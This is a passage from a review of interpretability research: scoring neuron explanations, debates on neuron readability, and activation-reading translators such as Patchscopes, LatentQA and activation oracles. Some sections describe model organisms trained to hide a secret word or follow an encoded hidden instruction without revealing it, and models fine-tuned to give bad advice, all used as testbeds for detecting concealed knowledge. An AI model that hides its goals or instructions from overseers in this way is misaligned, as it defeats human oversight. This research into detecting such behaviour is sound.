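The cost of simulation was a more immediate obstacle, because it requires a prediction for every token and an SAE can have millions of features. *Self-Ablating Transformers* (Ferrao, Pepper and colleagues, 2025) still used the original correlation score, but time and money limited the analysis to the neurons of one model with 3.6 million parameters. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* had by then introduced two cheaper tests that ask yes-or-no questions instead of requiring numerical predictions. In detection, a judge model uses an explanation to identify which passages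 contain a token that activates the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in the passages are marked, and the judge identifies which passages have the marks on tokens that activate the feature. SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs, uses a version of detection. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) defines its score as the share of passages that the judge classifies correctly.

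This score isn't comparable with OpenAI's, which is a correlation. A judge that guesses on an even mix of active and inactive passages gets 0.5, whereas meaningless predictions get about 0 on OpenAI's scale. A score of 0.6 is therefore only slightly better than guessing here, but would be fairly good on OpenAI's scale.

The tests that take less compute have the same weakness as simulation. If the passages where the feature doesn't fire are chosen at random, they will rarely be close enough to the feature's meaning to expose an explanation that is too broad. EleutherAI, a research group that maintains open tools for this work, warns that the problem gets worse as SAEs grow, because larger SAEs have more specific features. For example, the label "Europe" is too broad for a feature that fires on Portuguese fishing towns, but it is enough to tell passages about those towns from random text. EleutherAI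 also considered having a model write new text from the explanation and counting how often the feature fires on it. This does test whether the explanation is too broad, but only on the kinds of example the model writes.

### Good scores from networks that have learned nothing

An explanation that passes all these tests and correctly describes when a feature fires might still reveal nothing about what the model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) showed this with a simple control in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used models from Pythia, a family of open language models, with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same average size and spread, which left networks that can't predict text. They then trained SAEs on both the original and randomized models,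 had a Llama model write explanations for 100 features from each SAE, and scored the explanations by fuzzing.

For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped. The scores differed more clearly in the smallest models, where random networks scored relatively low. A further control, in which each token got a new random vector every time it appeared, scored close to chance, so the scoring wasn't simply broken.

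The likely reason is that a random network still passes on a lot of information about its input. Suppose an activation $x$ is a mixture of a few items from a large dictionary $D$, so that $x = Dz$ and most entries of $z$ are zero. Multiplying by any matrix $W$, including a random one, gives

$$Wx = (WD)z$$

which is a mixture of the same few items from a different dictionary. If one of the items is the word "serendipitous", an SAE can find it again on the other side. A model will then label the feature "the word serendipitous", and a judge will predict its activity almost perfectly. The label is true, and the network has computed nothing. Heap and colleagues got some support for this from toy models, and also found signs that random networks can make their inputs look sparser than they were. They left open which effect matters more.

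They did find a measure that separates trained networks from random ones. For each feature, they calculated the entropy of the distribution of its activity over tokens. A feature that fires only on "Lisbon" has an entropy of zero, while one that fires equally on four capitals has an entropy of $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as expected if features become more abstract. In random networks it stayed low, because the features continued to fire on one token or a few.

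Heap and colleagues claim only that a good average score isn't evidence that SAEs have found learned features, not that SAEs fail to find them. This matters when comparing translators, because explanations of single words will raise the average even though people learn little from them beyond what they can already see in the text.

### Describing what a neuron does to the output

The limit that OpenAI mentioned with its full-stop neuron remains even if an explanation predicts a neuron's activity perfectly. To describe what the neuron does, someone also has to look at its output. That is fairly easy, because each neuron has a fixed output vector $w$. When its activity is $a$, it adds

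$$a \cdot w$$

to the residual stream. In many newer models $a$ can be strongly negative, in which case the neuron pushes the stream in the opposite direction. Researchers call the two signs the neuron's poles, and each can have its own meaning.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that fires both on a prompt about a password-cracking tool and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The tool is John the Ripper and the author is John, and in both cases the neuron pushes the model towards "John". Judged only by its inputs, the neuron would seem to have two unrelated functions. An existing automated description of when it fires doesn't mention the name.

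Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of those layers. Facts were more spread out, and making the model get one wrong usually required changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represented related concepts.

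If this holds up, some of the low scores from 2023 came from describing what activates a neuron instead of what it does to the output. Cammarata, who had the original idea of getting GPT-4 to explain neurons, reports a similar case. A neuron associated with the Titanic seemed to have various unrelated functions, but it was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". His tool missed this because it only used the preceding text.

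### Whether single neurons are readable after all

Scores in 2026 vary enormously with the model and the test. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) compares ordinary models with a design that lets only a few neurons be active at once. GPT-4o mini explained 100 neurons from each, then used each explanation to sort ten active and ten silent passages:

| Model | Score (guessing = 0.5) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary, smallest | 0.565 |
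| Ordinary, predicts text as well as the sparse model | 0.605 |
| Ordinary, as wide as the sparse model | 0.667 |
| Sparse | 0.866 |

By these figures, ordinary neurons can barely be explained. About 1.7% were interpretable by the most generous measure in the 2023 OpenAI project. Cammarata's October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about large modern models. He estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model, have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and his team doesn't yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

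He thinks many of a neuron's apparently unrelated jobs developed from a single one. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later also "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it detected a random mixture of things. He explains the famous image neuron for cats and cars in a similar way. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, he now thinks it detects a V shape that both share.

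The obvious worry is that almost any two things have something in common if one looks hard enough. Cammarata calls his audits preliminary, and says the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how much weak activity to include. A firmer test is whether someone can use a description to predict a neuron it wasn't fitted to flatter. His colleagues attempted this in November. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, had AI agents run experiments on neurons in another Qwen model and write descriptions of them. They then gave the descriptions to a judge model, with these results:

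- The judge predicted whether a neuron would fire in a passage with 95% accuracy, compared with random text.
- It wrote passages that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.
- Its simulated activity could partly stand in for the real neuron. Switching a neuron off makes the model worse at predicting text, and the simulation recovered 73% of the recoverable damage.

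The last of these is the most convincing because it depends on what the neuron contributes to the model. It only covers strong activity, but Tigges and colleagues argue that strong activity is most of what matters. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%.

The 95% figure is weaker than it sounds, since random text is the easy comparison that EleutherAI warned about. It may also be a poor guide to ordinary use. Suppose the judge is wrong 5% of the time, whether or not the neuron fires, and the neuron fires in one passage in a hundred. Out of 10,000 passages, the judge will correctly flag 95 of the 100 where the neuron fires and wrongly flag 495 of the other 9,900, so more than four in five of its positive predictions will be wrong.

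Other researchers were unimpressed by the larger claim. Newsroom America reports that Chris Potts of Stanford, one of Huang's co-authors, considered Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a top model works. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it changed the big picture significantly. All three commented on the essay before Tigges and colleagues published their measurements.

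In a more specific reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested the finding about weak neurons on 23 open models. With the same 2.9% rise in error allowed, larger models could do without a larger share of their neurons but still needed a larger number. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed about 14,000 neurons per token, and the largest about 286,000. A complete set of correct labels for one token could therefore run to hundreds of thousands of entries. This doesn't contradict the claim that each neuron is readable, which inneratom-ai plans to test separately.

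The same post raises the question of whether neurons in the Qwen model that Tigges and colleagues used are as selective as they look. This mixture-of-experts model has a router that sends each token to a few of its many small sub-networks. In two other models of this type, inneratom-ai found that neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. This may not be true of Qwen, whose router depends much less on what the token is, but nobody has checked yet.

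Some of the disagreement may come from treating neurons and the residual stream as one problem. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects the residual stream, but not the neurons, to pack in more features than it has dimensions, because the stream needs compression much more and compressing everywhere would create too much interference. On this view, Cammarata could be right about neurons, but researchers who want to describe a whole activation would still face the original difficulty.

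The text used to study the neurons also matters. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks what was in Goodfire's dataset, and whether the results hold for gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. People most need to know what a model is doing in these cases, but a description fitted to ordinary text is also most likely to fail there. The post suggests testing whether an explanation helps someone predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt would, which none of the scores above measures.

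## Reading activations with a second model, and a test of whose knowledge comes out

GPT-4 described single neurons from lists of words and numbers, which wouldn't work for a residual-stream activation, which contains thousands of numbers. But language models already compute with such activations, so researchers can insert one directly into a translator in place of one of the translator's own. Two research groups did this in 2024 without training the translator for the task. *LatentQA* later trained one, and Li and colleagues then tested whether the answers came from the target or from the translator.

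### Inserting an activation into another prompt

Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, read an activation by moving it into an unrelated prompt. Suppose they want to know whether a model's activation for "United States" can reveal the country's largest city:

1. They run the target on a passage that mentions the United States and save the activation at the word "States" after some layer.
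2. They give the translator, which is usually the same model, the prompt "The largest city in x".
3. When the translator reaches a chosen layer, they replace its activation at "x" with the saved one.
4. The translator finishes its computation and writes up to 20 tokens. The answer is correct if they include "New York City".

If $h_i^{\ell}$ is the target's activation at position $i$ and layer $\ell$, and $\bar{h}_{i^*}^{\ell^*}$ is the translator's activation at the place where the new one goes, the replacement is

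$$\bar{h}_{i^*}^{\ell^*} \leftarrow f(h_i^{\ell})$$

$f$ can leave the activation unchanged when both models are copies of the same model, but if the models differ, researchers have to learn an $f$ that converts one model's activations into the other's.

The translator doesn't see the original passage, so the activation is its only source of information about that passage. But its remaining layers can add information from the translator's own knowledge. For example, the activation might identify only the country, and the translator might supply New York. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only that the translator's later layers can get the information out of the activation, not that the activation contains all of it.

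The researchers compared their method with linear probes on 12 kinds of fact and common knowledge, using GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. Their method was significantly more accurate on six and clearly worse on one. For naming a company's CEO, it scored 47.8% and the probe 5.0%. The comparison favours their method, though, because a probe can't name a CEO who wasn't in its training data, and half the tasks had fewer than 40 examples. They also inserted each activation at every layer of the translator in turn, and counted the answer as correct if any attempt succeeded.

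In a more revealing experiment, the researchers took the activation at the last word of "Diana, Princess of Wales" from different layers and inserted it into a prompt that asks for a description. With activations from the first two layers, the translator produced "Country in the United Kingdom". With the layer 5 activation, it described the title given to the wife of the Prince of Wales, and with the layer 6 activation, it described Diana herself. The translator had the same knowledge of Diana each time, so that knowledge doesn't explain why the descriptions changed. They probably changed because the target model had combined "Wales" with the earlier words, although the researchers also changed the layer at which they inserted the activation.

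*SelfIE* (Chen, Vondrick and Mao, 2024) uses nearly the same procedure but asks for a summary. The prompt contains five placeholders where a message would normally go, followed by the start of a reply, "Sure, I'll summarize your message:". At an early layer, all five placeholders are replaced with the activation, and the model continues as if it had read a message there.

They noticed that the model often kept writing after it had used up what was in the activation. If it writes "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", the activation may have contained only "Mount Everest". They therefore scored each token $t_i$ by how much the activation $h$ raised its probability, given the prompt $I$ and the tokens already written:

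$$\text{score}_i = P(t_i \mid I, t_{<i}, h) - P(t_i \mid I, t_{<i})$$

Suppose that after "Mount", the probability of "Everest" is 0.95 with the activation and 0.30 without it. Its score is the difference, 0.65. If the probability of "attraction", given the words before it, is 0.90 either way, its score is 0, and a reader can ignore it.

This removes invented details that the translator would have written without the activation, but not those it infers from the activation using its own knowledge. Suppose an activation contains only "Lisbon" and the translator writes "a city in Portugal". "Portugal" gets a high score because the translator probably wouldn't have written it without the activation, but the target may never have linked Lisbon to Portugal.

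Chen and colleagues base their claim that their translations are faithful mainly on a test with text-based games. The model read a description of objects and actions, and the translator then chose between two possible states of an object, such as open or closed. It was right about 60 to 80% of the time, roughly as often as a probe trained on 100 examples. This shows that the activations contain the object's state and that the translator can retrieve it. The test only weakly supports the paper's longer accounts of the model's reasoning, such as the claim that a string of exclamation marks made the model see a request as urgent and comply with it.

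They have better evidence from editing the model. When they told Llama 2 to value humans above aliens, it did so in all 100 test scenarios. They then adjusted one layer to produce an activation whose translation was about equality, and the model favoured humans in only 2% of scenarios. When they adjusted the layer towards a randomly chosen activation instead, the model still favoured humans in 95% of scenarios. So the translation identified something that affected the model's behaviour.

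### Training a translator on questions and answers

Untrained translators are unreliable, probably because an activation from the middle of a model differs from the vectors that normally occur at the start. In the two-choice test, the smallest Llama 2 model answered with neither option 27% of the time. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) describes similar trouble with a newer model, Qwen3-4B. When the researchers inserted an activation from a scientific abstract and asked for the topic, the model replied that the document was empty. When they prompted the model to continue, it produced some information about the topic, but 100 of 500 outputs collapsed into repetition.

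*LatentQA* deals with this by training the translator with Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT). The training questions are about instructions that the researchers gave the target. For example, they tell a model to be a pirate and ask what colour the sky is, and it answers "It be blue, matey". OpenAI's o1-preview then writes questions and answers about the conversation, such as "How will the assistant speak?" with the answer "Like a pirate". The translator learns to answer these questions from the target's activations as it reads the conversation.

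The full set has 16,732 items. Of these, 4,670 are about goals and 3,359 about personas, and the other 8,703 are about information supplied in the prompt. The translator starts as a copy of the target. It receives the target's activations from layer 15 at its own first layer, so that it has as many layers as possible to process them, followed by a question. Training adjusts it to make the correct answer more likely, which means minimising

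$$-\log P(\text{answer} \mid \text{activations}, \text{question})$$

Unlike the 2024 methods, LIT gives the translator the activations at many positions in the text, not just one.

In early experiments, the translator often failed on new kinds of data. The researchers suspected it could take a shortcut by recovering the words "be a pirate" from the activations at those words, so in some of the training data they kept only the activations for the question about the sky. Those still carry traces of the instruction, because the target's attention steps copy information forward from earlier words.

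This makes the shortcut harder, but the answers still describe the instruction rather than anything found in the activations, which is why the paper's abstract calls the data "pseudo-labeled". If the target ignored the instruction, the answer would still be "like a pirate". To reduce these mismatches, the researchers worded the instructions more forcefully and had a more capable model write some of the conversations. But in those conversations, the answers describe that model's behaviour, and the target only read the text.

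The trained translator did much better than the untrained ones. In one test, a hidden instruction told the target to pretend to be a famous person, and the translator had to identify that person from the target's activations on the user's messages. It beat SelfIE by about 76 percentage points. It also beat GPT-4, which read the whole conversation except the hidden instruction, by 2.7 points on an easy list of people and 18.7 points on a list of only scientists. In one case, the answers hinted at a codebreaker, which fits both Alan Turing and Claude Shannon, and the translator gave more precise information pointing to Shannon.

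The translator therefore had information that GPT-4 lacked, but the target had received that information as text in its instructions. Anyone who can record the target's activations can usually read its instructions too, so the information isn't privileged in Li and colleagues' sense.

*LatentQA* also reports that LIT beat linear probes by an average of 32.2 points at answering factual questions about a subject. The researchers could also use the translator to steer the target model, by changing the target until the translator was more likely to give a chosen answer about it. *Doc2LoRA* reports that it couldn't reproduce LIT from the released code and trained model, but Li and colleagues retrained it with the default settings and got results consistent with the original. A survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), credits LIT with addressing the mismatch that affects untrained translators,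 but lists how well the learned translation generalises as an open problem.

### The same questions without the activations

Li and colleagues started with the factual questions that both *Patchscopes* and *LatentQA* had used as evidence. In a typical item, the target reads a phrase about a New Zealand coin, and the translator has to name the country's currency. They added a control in which the translator receives the phrase and the question as ordinary text, with no activations.

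Across six kinds of question, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.64 from the text alone. LIT also averaged 0.64, and Patchscopes averaged 0.38. With Mistral's Ministral 8B, the text alone scored 0.68, LIT 0.61 and Patchscopes 0.27. The Patchscopes figures are the least certain, because the Patchscopes average for Llama rose to 0.49 when Li and colleagues ran their released code in sequence instead of in parallel.

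LIT did significantly better than the text-only control on two kinds of question about athletes and significantly worse on one kind about food. The scoring also put the control at a disadvantage, because it counted only the first 20 tokens of an answer and an ordinary chat model tends to take longer to give the answer.

The control shows that these scores can't establish whether a translator reads what the target has worked out, since a translator that did read the target's knowledge of currencies could get the same score as one that didn't. Researchers have since run similar comparisons on models' natural behaviour, using a reader that sees only the transcript.

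Using a different model as the translator would reduce the overlap between its knowledge and the target's, but this barely worked when Li and colleagues trained Ministral to read Llama's activations with LIT. Ministral scored 0.00 on currencies, compared with 0.79 for a copy of Llama. Given activations from a phrase about paella and the Balearic Islands, it named Japan as the country of origin. The researchers acknowledge that better training might fix this.

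### Rebuilding the input text

LIT's translator never receives the text, which might suggest that its answers come from the target's internal state. Li and colleagues tested this with text inversion. Using passages from a collection of 8.8 million, they trained a copy of Llama to reconstruct the target's input from its layer-15 activations. They then gave the reconstructed text to an ordinary Llama model and asked it the same factual questions.

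Reconstruction from the activations at every position, the same input LIT receives, was almost perfect, scoring 95 out of 100 on BLEU. The ordinary model averaged 0.64 when answering from the rebuilt text, the same as LIT and the same as when it answered from the original text.

A single activation, which is what Patchscopes uses, preserves much less. The best reconstructions scored only 13 on BLEU and usually kept the form of a sentence while changing the details. For example, "After moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" became "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005". Answers based on these reconstructions still averaged about 0.31. Patchscopes averaged 0.38 when it could try every layer of the translator, but only about 0.10 when Li and colleagues limited it to one layer.

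So a translator could answer most of these questions by recovering the input text from the activations and using its own knowledge. The experiment doesn't show that LIT's translator does this, since a separate model did the reconstruction.

### Facts that only one model knows

To separate the two models' knowledge, Li and colleagues made PersonaQA, a dataset about 72 invented people. Each person has a country and a favourite food, drink, sport, kind of music and board game. They had language models write 250 biographies and 250 interviews for each person, and trained target models on these texts. They then ran a target model on "My name is" followed by a person's name, and asked the translator about that person.

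They made three versions of the dataset. In the original, the details fit common associations with the name. In the shuffled version, they reassigned the details at random, so the name is no longer a useful clue. In the fantasy version, the names, countries and favourite things are made up, so the translator can't reach the answer by guessing a common country or sport. The table shows Li and colleagues' scores for naming the country, using Llama models.

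| Version | Example of a person | Text only | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Mohammad Aziz, from Pakistan, likes cricket | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.72 |
| Shuffled | Mohammad Aziz, from France, likes skiing | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Fantasy | Gravos Brixuna, from Veloria, likes Zephyrball | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

On the original version, LIT scored twice as high as the text-only control on people who don't exist, but the shuffled version shows that it was mostly relying on their names. When Li and colleagues marked LIT's answers about the shuffled target against the original countries, the score rose from 0.03 to 0.94. LIT's answer for Mohammad Aziz was Pakistan, although the target had been trained that he came from France.

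Patchscopes did somewhat better on two of the shuffled details, scoring 0.24 for sports and 0.27 for board games. Li and colleagues suspected that this was because it had many attempts at each question, and there are few popular sports to guess from. They asked an ordinary Llama model the same questions repeatedly, without any activations, and counted a question as correct if any attempt was right. It scored 0.19 on both details. In the fantasy version, where a lucky guess is almost impossible, both translation methods scored zero on every detail.

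The targets had learned the fantasy facts. When asked directly, the Llama target gave the right country 86% of the time and the right board game 50% of the time, while an untrained model never did. But this shows only that the facts were in the target's weights. Little in the sentence "My name is Gravos Brixuna" prompts a model to retrieve his favourite board game, so the fact may not have been in the activations. If it wasn't, even a perfect translator would have failed.

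The shuffled result has a similar weakness. Before its extra training, the target had presumably learned to associate names like Mohammad Aziz with Pakistan, and its activations may still have reflected that association. If so, "Pakistan" could fairly describe the activations without matching the target's output.

### A probe, and the test in reverse

Li and colleagues trained a linear probe on the activations to check whether they contained the facts. They made a larger fantasy dataset with 200 people and at most ten possible answers for each detail, then trained the probe on 160 people and tested it on the other 40. They also trained the translator on the fantasy world before training it with LIT, but left out the people in the test.

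In the reverse test, the translator kept its knowledge of the fantasy world, but the target was an ordinary Llama model that had never encountered it. A faithful translator should have scored zero, because the target contained no facts about that world.

| Detail | Probe, target taught | LIT, target taught | LIT, target not taught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Food | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
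| Drink | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Music | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Sport | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| Board game | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.27 |

LIT scored about as well when the target hadn't learned the facts as when it had. The last two columns aren't strictly comparable, because the reverse test used names that the translator had learned about. But the answers in the last column can't have come from the target, so they must have come from the translator. Patchscopes showed the same pattern, averaging 0.35 when the target had learned the facts and 0.37 when it hadn't. This is the clearest evidence in the paper, because leftover associations in the target can't explain it.

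The probe's scores are harder to interpret. A probe has no knowledge of the world beyond its training examples, so Li and colleagues think its correct answers more likely came from the activations. It was right about one time in four, whereas guessing would score 0.10 if the ten answers were equally common, which suggests that the activations contained some of the information. But the target could recall most of the details other than countries when asked directly, so either the activations contained little of this information or a linear probe couldn't extract most of it. LIT's similar score with the taught target therefore doesn't show that LIT was reading the same information as the probe, especially since LIT scored as well when there was no information to read.

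Another of Li and colleagues' experiments does show information passing from target to translator. They gave the shuffled target a description of a person, ending with "Their name is". The translator had learned the same names with the original, unshuffled details. It produced part of the correct name up to 14% of the time when reading the target's last layers, but never the full name. Their explanation is that the target was already about to write the first name, and the translator, which has nearly the same weights, completed that step. They point out that applying the target's own final scoring step to the activation would show this more simply.

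### When the question supplies the answer

A translator can also take its answer from the wording of the question. When Li and colleagues reworded their factual questions without changing the meaning, LIT's average score fell by 0.044. The effect on individual questions could be much larger. Asking for "the birthplace of" a food instead of its "birthplace of origin" cut accuracy by as much as 60%.

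They also added wrong suggestions to the questions. When the question about the New Zealand coin included a tentative guess that the currency was the forint, LIT's translator corrected it to the New Zealand dollar. When the question instead stated that the currency must be the shekel, the translator replied that it "is indeed the Shekel". Someone who suspects a model of a particular motive and asks a translator to confirm it could likewise get a yes even if the suspicion is wrong.

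Li and colleagues tested only models with about 8 billion parameters, mostly on factual questions, so larger translators or other uses might give better results. Their few experiments on other tasks showed the same pattern. They also used a translator with fairly limited training. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes earlier translators of this kind as narrowly trained and tested. Later ones with more varied training do recover some facts that researchers trained into a target model.

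For future tests, Li and colleagues suggest collecting inputs to which the target and the translator give different answers. If the translator changes its answer when it receives the target's activations, that would be a sign that it is reading the target's knowledge instead of relying on its own.

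## Activation oracles that answer questions about activations

LatentQA's translator was trained on a single kind of question, about instructions in the target's prompt. In *Activation Oracles* (December 2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues gave a translator more varied training to test whether it could answer questions quite unlike those it had trained on. They call this kind of translator an activation oracle. Many of their tests use model organisms whose secrets appear in neither the input nor the oracle's training data, which partly addresses Li and colleagues' objections.

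### Adding activations to the oracle's own

The oracle is a copy of the target with extra training. Its prompt contains the number of the layer that the activations came from, a question mark as a placeholder for each activation, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" At layer 1, the researchers change the oracle's own activation $h_i$ at each placeholder by adding the target's activation $v_i$, rescaled to the same length:

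$$h_i' = h_i + \|h_i\| \frac{v_i}{\|v_i\|}$$

Suppose each activation had only two numbers. If $h_i$ is (3, 4), its length is 5. If the target activation $v_i$ is (0, 20), its direction is (0, 1), so the result is (3, 4) + 5 × (0, 1) = (3, 9). A target activation of (0, 200) would give the same result, so the oracle receives an activation's direction but not its length. It can therefore accept activations of very different lengths without further adjustment, including the difference between two models' activations.

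LatentQA replaced the translator's activation instead of adding to it. When Karvonen and colleagues tried this at layer 1, the activations grew about 100,000-fold during training.

### A million varied examples

The oracle trains on about a million examples of three kinds:

- 600,000 ask it to predict the words just before or after the activations, in web pages and chats. These need no labels, so researchers can make as many as they like.
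- 336,000 are yes-or-no questions adapted from seven existing datasets, such as whether a film review is positive or a statement is true.
- 64,000 are LatentQA's questions about instructions.

The researchers added these one kind at a time and tested 12 combinations of model and task. Ten did best with the full mixture. The larger number of examples could explain this, so they also compared two oracles for Qwen3-8B with 400,000 examples each. One trained only on questions and answers, while the other used 60% of its examples for predicting words. The second did better on most tests, although it trained on far fewer questions. Training on features from sparse autoencoders, however, brought little or no improvement on the tests with secrets.

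More than a quarter of the examples train the oracle to recover the words before an activation. This is text inversion, the shortcut that makes the oracle's answers hard to interpret.

### Models with planted secrets

Researchers had trained 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, to play a game called Taboo. Each copy gave hints about a different secret word, such as "moon" or "gold", without ever saying it. Karvonen and colleagues told each copy to reveal its word, which it didn't do, and gave its activations to an oracle trained only on the original Gemma. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals.

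In another test, a Llama model received an encoded hidden instruction and learned to follow it without revealing it. The oracle recovered 59% of these instructions, versus 52% for the best earlier method using internals. Prompting did even better, because researchers could get the target model to reveal the instruction. This test is also weaker evidence of privileged information, because the instruction was in the input and an oracle could have recovered the encoded text and decoded it.

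For the misalignment test, the researchers trained six models to give bad advice about finance, medicine or extreme sports, with an equal amount of ordinary chat mixed in. They asked each model and its original version for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, then subtracted one set of activations from the other. The subtraction removes most of what the joke contributes and leaves the effect of the training. The oracle described the difference, and a GPT-5 agent used ten of its descriptions to work out what the training was about.

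The agent scored 2 out of 5 on average, the same as an earlier method that needed tuning for each task. A score of 2 means the agent identified the subject, such as finance, but missed that the advice was bad. The researchers doubt that higher scores were possible, because only one of the six models often gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions. But the training had still taught the models to give bad advice on their own subjects, so the agent could have found more than the subject area.

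The last of these tests used a new version of PersonaQA's shuffled facts, with 100 invented people. Oracles for three open models named the right detail about 14% of the time, versus about 5% for an untrained translator. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%, although more varied training made no clear difference for that model. As in Li and colleagues' tests, some right answers could be lucky guesses, and running the same oracles on the original models would show how many.

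### What the oracle adds to the input

Success at Taboo is much harder to explain by text inversion or guessing. The twenty target models read the same prompts, so rebuilding a prompt can't reveal which word a model is hiding. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) point out in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language Model Internals* that an oracle without the activations would be right for at most one model in twenty. The four oracles they tested named the right word in 22 to 43% of written answers. Some of the oracles' answers therefore convey privileged information rather than just repeating the input.

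This doesn't establish how often they do so in ordinary use, because planted secrets may be unusually easy to read. The Taboo models' training data was 90% ordinary chat, to make the secret less obvious, and the oracle was wrong about four times in five on those models.

In its summary of the work, Anthropic warns that an oracle may also draw conclusions that the target model never reached, like a translator that infers "Portugal" from "Lisbon". In Taboo, the oracle might work out "moon" from activations related to tides and night.

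### Vague answers and invented details

Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, tried the published oracles for Qwen3 models on tasks closer to safety work. Many of the tasks involved a model's reasoning, such as why it was about to abandon a line of thought. Of 77 answers, 49% were vague or generic, and more specific answers were often wrong. For a problem about arranging plates, the oracle described arranging the letters in "BANANA". Asked to predict the answers to arithmetic problems, it kept offering 10 and 12, even when the correct answers were 138 and −8,369.

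The researchers also tested whether the oracle was relying on nearby words. The target worked on two versions of 25 problems, one complete and one missing a necessary fact. The researchers chose 54 neutral phrases that appeared in its reasoning on both versions, such as "That means we only need to", and gave the oracle the activations for each phrase from both. For 53 of the 54 phrases, the oracle gave the same verdict for both versions on whether information was missing, and it never named the missing fact. This would be a clear failure if the target had noticed the gap, but if it hadn't, its activations may have held nothing for the oracle to report.

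When asked why the target was about to change course, the oracle gave a correct and specific answer about 10% of the time. That fell to about 5% after the researchers removed cases that another model could answer from the preceding text. They then edited some of the earlier reasoning so that the target changed course for a different reason. Whenever the oracle updated its answer correctly, it was repeating a keyword from the text just before the activations it had received.

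One result was encouraging. The researchers steered a model very slightly towards talking like a pirate, so that its text barely changed. A model that read only the text did not detect the change, but the oracle did. Jakkli and colleagues attribute most of the failures to the training, and suggest using models' own reasoning as training text and teaching oracles to express uncertainty.

### Clues in the question

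Li and colleagues had found that a translator's answers could depend on the wording of the question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw the same problem when they trained oracles for Claude Opus 4.6. Simple rewordings moved the scores by about 10 points in either direction. In one test, they compared "Why did the assistant answer with this?" with "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?" The second question suggests an answer, so a change in score isn't surprising.

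Their oracles also invented explanations. Given activations from a conversation about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle claimed that users chose the name "C4YOURSELF" to be "sticky" in their minds. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found such inventions harder to interpret than the ones in unprompted descriptions, because the oracle can build a story around the question. They think that training the oracles minimally, on only LatentQA's questions, probably made both problems worse. But after first training to predict words on two or three million passages, some oracles ignored the question and tried to reproduce the preceding text.

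Researchers can remove some of these clues. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks whether a model believes it is being evaluated or deployed, then repeats the question with the options reversed and averages the results. This cancels any preference for the last option, but both versions of the question still assume that the model has a belief about this. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) goes further by first having a model write out the text recovered from the activation without seeing the question.

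### Four changes to the training

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to make oracles less vague and less inventive. They made four changes to the original training:

- **New questions.** Claude Sonnet 4.6 divides a passage of the target's reasoning in two and writes a question about the second part. The question should be hard to answer from the text of the first part, but possible to answer from its activations.
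- **The target's own text.** The oracle practises predicting words in reasoning that the target wrote, instead of in web pages.
- **More layers.** The oracle receives activations from five neighbouring layers, a little past the middle of the model, instead of one layer.
- **A stronger signal.** The researchers doubled the size of the added activation.

They also released AObench, a set of 11 tests for oracles. Some, including Taboo and predicting changes in reasoning, come from earlier work. Others check whether the oracle gives specific answers and whether it invents details. In one test, the oracle receives activations for identical words from different contexts, and the researchers check whether its answers differ as they should.

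On a scale where guessing scores 0, the oracle scored 0.244 with the original training and 0.435 with all four changes. The new questions alone raised the score to 0.310, more than any other single change. But Sonnet writes these questions without seeing the activations, so some may be about things the target hasn't computed yet, and training on those would still reward guessing.

Bauer and colleagues describe the gains in capability as marginal but the oracles as much more pleasant to use. The score for avoiding invention rose from 68.8% to 84.6%, apart from an early setback when the new questions led to more specific claims. Specificity rose from 0.076 to 0.205, which is still low. Oracles trained for particular tasks could match linear probes but never clearly beat them. The researchers also trained a control that received the preceding text instead of activations, and it did about as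 well as the oracle. They ran this control only once and don't consider the result strong evidence. If the result held up, oracles could still help people study what an activation contains but would add little to monitoring based on text.

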